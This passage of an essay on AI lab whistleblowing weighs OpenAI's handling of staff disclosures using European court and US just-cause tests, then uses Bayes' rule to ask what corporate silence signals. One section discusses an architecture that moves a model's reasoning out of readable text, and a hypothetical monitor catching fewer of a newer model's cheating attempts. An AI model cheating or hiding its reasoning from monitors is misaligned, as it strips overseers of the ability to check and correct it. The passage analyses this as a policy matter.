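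This arrangement adds another group of people who might leak, and the public has to take their word for what they saw. The company can weaken their independence. Mother Jones argued that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what outsiders examine. Even an honest assessor can miss a problem, especially if it has to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

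The best argument for allowing public disclosure as a last resort is that it gives companies a reason to make the other routes work. Thezvi accepts this but thinks a promised right to publish confidential information goes too far. He doubts any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expects the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He prefers "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn", under which someone who believes the danger is great enough breaks the rules and accepts the consequences. He would still protect that person from lawsuits and blacklisting.

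Penalties for disclosure should discourage trivial leaks, but the people who speak anyway will be the bravest or the richest, not necessarily those with the best evidence. An independent body can assess the evidence directly, so it is the best default for concerns that depend on confidential material. Public disclosure is still needed as a fallback, because a lab could otherwise make the independent body useless by denying it information.

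### Six tests

Six criteria from the European Court of Human Rights help in judging what a company does to an employee. The court set them out in *Guja v. Moldova* and refined them in *Halet v. Luxembourg*. *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg LuxLeaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection* (Voorhoof, 2023) lists them as the availability of other channels, the authenticity of the information, the whistleblower's good faith, the public interest, the harm to the employer and the severity of the punishment.

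American labour arbitrators, who settle disputes between employers and unions, ask whether an employer had "just cause". The arbitrator Daugherty turned this into a list of questions in *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause* (1966). Most Americans outside unions lack this protection because their employers can usually dismiss them at will. But according to Foley & Lardner's *Do You Know the Seven Factors That Comprise Just Cause* (2013), an unfair investigation can still help an employee show that the real reason for a dismissal was an illegal one, such as age discrimination.

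The following tests draw on both traditions. They leave out whether the employee acted in good faith because they are for judging the company's response, and because an angry employee can still give an accurate warning.

1. **Could the information help someone copy the system?** Secrecy is easiest to justify when a rival could use the information or a less careful group could build the same system without safeguards. If neither could happen, the company may only be protecting its reputation. Details of a security weakness are an exception, since they could help a thief.

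2. **Who received it?** A director already has duties to the company, an assessor has usually promised secrecy, and a journalist will probably publish. The same page can therefore do very different amounts of harm. A company that punishes someone for informing a director can hardly say that it was keeping the information from outsiders.

3. **Was the rule clear beforehand and applied evenly?** An employee cannot follow a rule she had no way of knowing. If nearly everyone breaks a vague rule, managers can enforce it only against people they dislike. The University of California's *Seven Tests of Just Cause*, a checklist for managers, asks whether they apply work rules consistently.

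4. **Was the employee given reasons and a review by someone independent?** She cannot correct a mistake without knowing what the company thinks she did. The University of California asks its managers whether they have let the employee respond to the evidence and whether they are prepared to discard what they cannot validate. Independence matters because a manager who is tired of someone's objections may find weak evidence against them convincing.

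5. **Was the penalty in proportion?** A harsh penalty also affects the people who see it. In Halet's case, the court found that dismissal combined with a criminal conviction would deter him and any other whistleblower, according to ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)*. Equity can make a penalty at an AI lab much larger than it looks. Hilton said that OpenAI's joining agreements once threatened employees with the loss of vested equity if the company fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI later withdrew that term.

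6. **Does any workable route for the concern remain?** A company can reasonably forbid employees to go to the press if they can reach someone who understands the danger, is independent of the people responsible for it and has the power to act. If it closes every such route, the warning is lost, even if each restriction had a sensible purpose. A route that immediately exposes the employee to her managers is not much use either.

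The European court examined its criteria in no fixed order and treated none as more important than the others, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2023). Daugherty was stricter, and wrote that a single "no" normally meant the employer lacked just cause. Neither approach quite fits the question of suppression. A lab that fires a spy without giving written reasons has followed poor procedure but has not suppressed a warning. Whether staff have a workable route for raising concerns should carry the most weight, because without one people may remain exposed to a danger they don't know about.

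The table applies the tests to four acts at OpenAI. Much of its information about Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and document comes from his own account.

| Test | Aschenbrenner's memo to the board | His document for outside researchers | The exit clause of 2024 | The Signal conversations of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it help someone copy the system? | Probably not, but the text is not public | Probably not, judging by the line OpenAI cited | No. It restricted criticism, even from public facts | Unknown |
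| Who received it? | Board members, after some colleagues and leaders | Three outside researchers | The clause covered criticism made to anyone | Greenblatt, for some of the chats. Whether he passed anything on is disputed |
| Clear rule, evenly applied? | Unknown | Disputed. Enforcement against others is unknown | No. Many learned the terms only on leaving | Disputed. Enforcement against others is unknown |
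| Reasons and independent review? | He got a reason. Review unknown | He got reasons. Review unknown | No review. Some had seven days to sign | Only general spoken reasons, the researchers say. Review unknown |
| Proportionate penalty? | No, if the warning was for telling directors | Doubtful | No. Refusing put vested equity at risk | Unknown, because the breach is unknown |
| Workable route left? | Doubtful. The board was the route he used | Unknown | Very limited. Signatories could not openly criticise the company | Partly. Internal and official channels remained, but access to outside experts was uncertain |

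The exit clause is the clearest case of suppression. Outsiders can tell from the contract, without knowing what any executive intended, that it restricted criticism unrelated to copying a model.

The warning over the memo also looks like suppression if Aschenbrenner described it accurately. OpenAI would have a better case if the written warning turned out to concern the memo's treatment of Chinese colleagues rather than his contact with the board.

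OpenAI had more reason to object to the document, since a company may want to approve internal drafts before employees share them outside. The penalty is harder to defend, because Aschenbrenner stood to lose his job over a planning line of little use to a rival, along with equity he was about to earn, which Thezvi puts at close to $1 million. The public facts do not settle whether the Signal conversations were a serious breach or a routine part of the METR investigation.

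### When the design is the evidence

The hardest cell in the table to fill in is whether the Signal conversations could have helped someone copy the system. Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores* (2026) reports that The Information's September article, which set off the leak investigation, relied on a source who said Astra used a technique called "recurrent depth". Such a network generally runs its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so more of its work can happen outside the readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused, and nobody has shown that the researchers discussed this technique with Greenblatt.

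But suppose an employee told an outside expert that a new model loops through its layers in this way. A rival lab could use the idea to build a more capable model, while a safety researcher could use it to understand why the model's written reasoning no longer shows most of its work. In many disputes, a company can redact the secret and leave the evidence of danger visible, but here they are the same information.

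A lab can still share some of the evidence without revealing the design. For example, if a monitor that reads a model's reasoning caught 90 out of 100 attempts to cheat by the old model but only 55 out of 100 by the new one, the lab could publish those figures without explaining what it had changed. According to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI has already disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor.

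But test results do not exist until the lab has trained a model, so an employee who wants to give a warning before training may have only the design to show. Test results also do not explain why the new model's reasoning became less readable. Different training might make it readable again if the model simply learned to write shorter notes, but might help very little if the design moves most of the reasoning out of the text. An expert would need to know something about the design to tell which problem the lab had.

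The answer to the copying test is therefore "yes", which is a good reason to keep the design out of a newspaper but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an expert who has promised secrecy. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes architectures without making this distinction.

A lab could instead let two named assessors read the design on its premises, without making copies, and publish only their conclusion about whether people could still monitor the model. The assessors would remember the idea, so it could still leak. But if a lab tells the public that it keeps its models safe by reading their reasoning, it should accept that risk to let an outsider check whether a new design will make that impossible.

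The timing of a conversation matters too. After The Information published its article, telling someone the general idea would have revealed less than it would have a month earlier, but the details needed to make such a model work could still have been valuable.

### How much outsiders can learn from silence

Outsiders can rarely judge a dismissal because the company holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the messages and the record of how it treated other employees. The fired employee may not know the full accusation and has a motive to leave out anything embarrassing. If the dispute involves a real secret, neither side can publish the best evidence.

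Judges disagree about such cases even though they have far more information than newspaper readers. Luxembourg's Court of Appeal decided that the public interest in Halet's documents did not outweigh the harm to PwC, and a smaller panel of the European court agreed, according to Oxford Law Blogs. The Grand Chamber then ruled for Halet, with five judges dissenting.

People without access to the evidence may treat a company's silence as a sign of guilt. OpenAI defended the October firings but "was not more specific about why they were fired", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, can be used to work out how much that silence should count:

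chance of a pretext after the evidence = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the chance of a pretext before the evidence, a is how often employers with a pretext would produce that evidence, and b is how often employers with a genuine reason would. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a dismissal was a pretext. Suppose also that 95% of employers with a pretext stay silent, and that 85% of those with a genuine reason do too, because their lawyers advise it. If the employer stays silent, the chance of a pretext becomes (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85), or about 32%.

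| What the outsider learns | How often with a pretext | How often with a genuine reason | Chance of a pretext afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives no specific reason | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| The company gives a specific written reason | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| An independent reviewer upholds the dismissal | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| An independent reviewer rejects the dismissal | 80% | 10% | 77% |

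Silence changes the outsider's belief by only two percentage points, while a written reason or an independent review changes it much more. Each row starts from the same initial belief of 30%.

People therefore leave such a dispute with roughly the beliefs they started with. Someone who began at 60% because of OpenAI's past conduct would end at 63% after the same silence. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the October firings believed the researchers, as he expected given the company's record. That record may be a reasonable basis for believing them, but OpenAI's silence added little evidence.

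A written reason helps only if it is specific enough for the employee to refute. If a company falsely claims that she sent a certain file on a certain day, she may be able to prove that she didn't. A phrase such as "mishandled sensitive information" should count as giving no reason, because an employer could use it whether it was protecting information or suppressing dissent. A reason that is specific but trivial can make a pretext look more likely.

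Review has a similar weakness if the company chooses a friendly reviewer. Suppose that reviewer upholds 70% of pretexts instead of 20%, and still upholds 90% of genuine cases. A decision in the company's favour would then reduce the chance that the case is a pretext only from 30% to 25%. The employee should have a say in choosing the reviewer, and the reviewer should be able to see how the company treated other people who did similar things.

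Employers have serious reasons to resist demands for openness. A public accusation could damage the former employee's career, lead to a defamation suit and expose colleagues who gave evidence in confidence. Opposing lawyers could use anything the employer said in court. If the employee really did leak a secret, describing the leak might confirm it to competitors. Thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts that the company might struggle to explain itself for legal, ethical and practical reasons even if it had acted properly.

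These are good reasons not to publish the file, but most do not apply to showing it to a reviewer who has promised secrecy. The reviewer could publish a short decision stating whether the company had proved a serious breach, applied its rules evenly and chosen a fair penalty. A court might still order the company to hand over the reviewer's findings, and a lab that dismisses people at will normally has no duty to take that legal risk. But thezvi argued that only "costly or otherwise credible signals" from OpenAI could convince its staff that safety advocacy was welcome, and agreeing to a review it might lose would be one such signal.

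If labs routinely gave reasons or accepted reviews, silence would also become more informative. Suppose only 20% of employers with a genuine reason stayed silent, instead of 85%, while those with a pretext behaved as before. An outsider who initially put the chance of a pretext at 30% would then raise it to 67% if the employer stayed silent.
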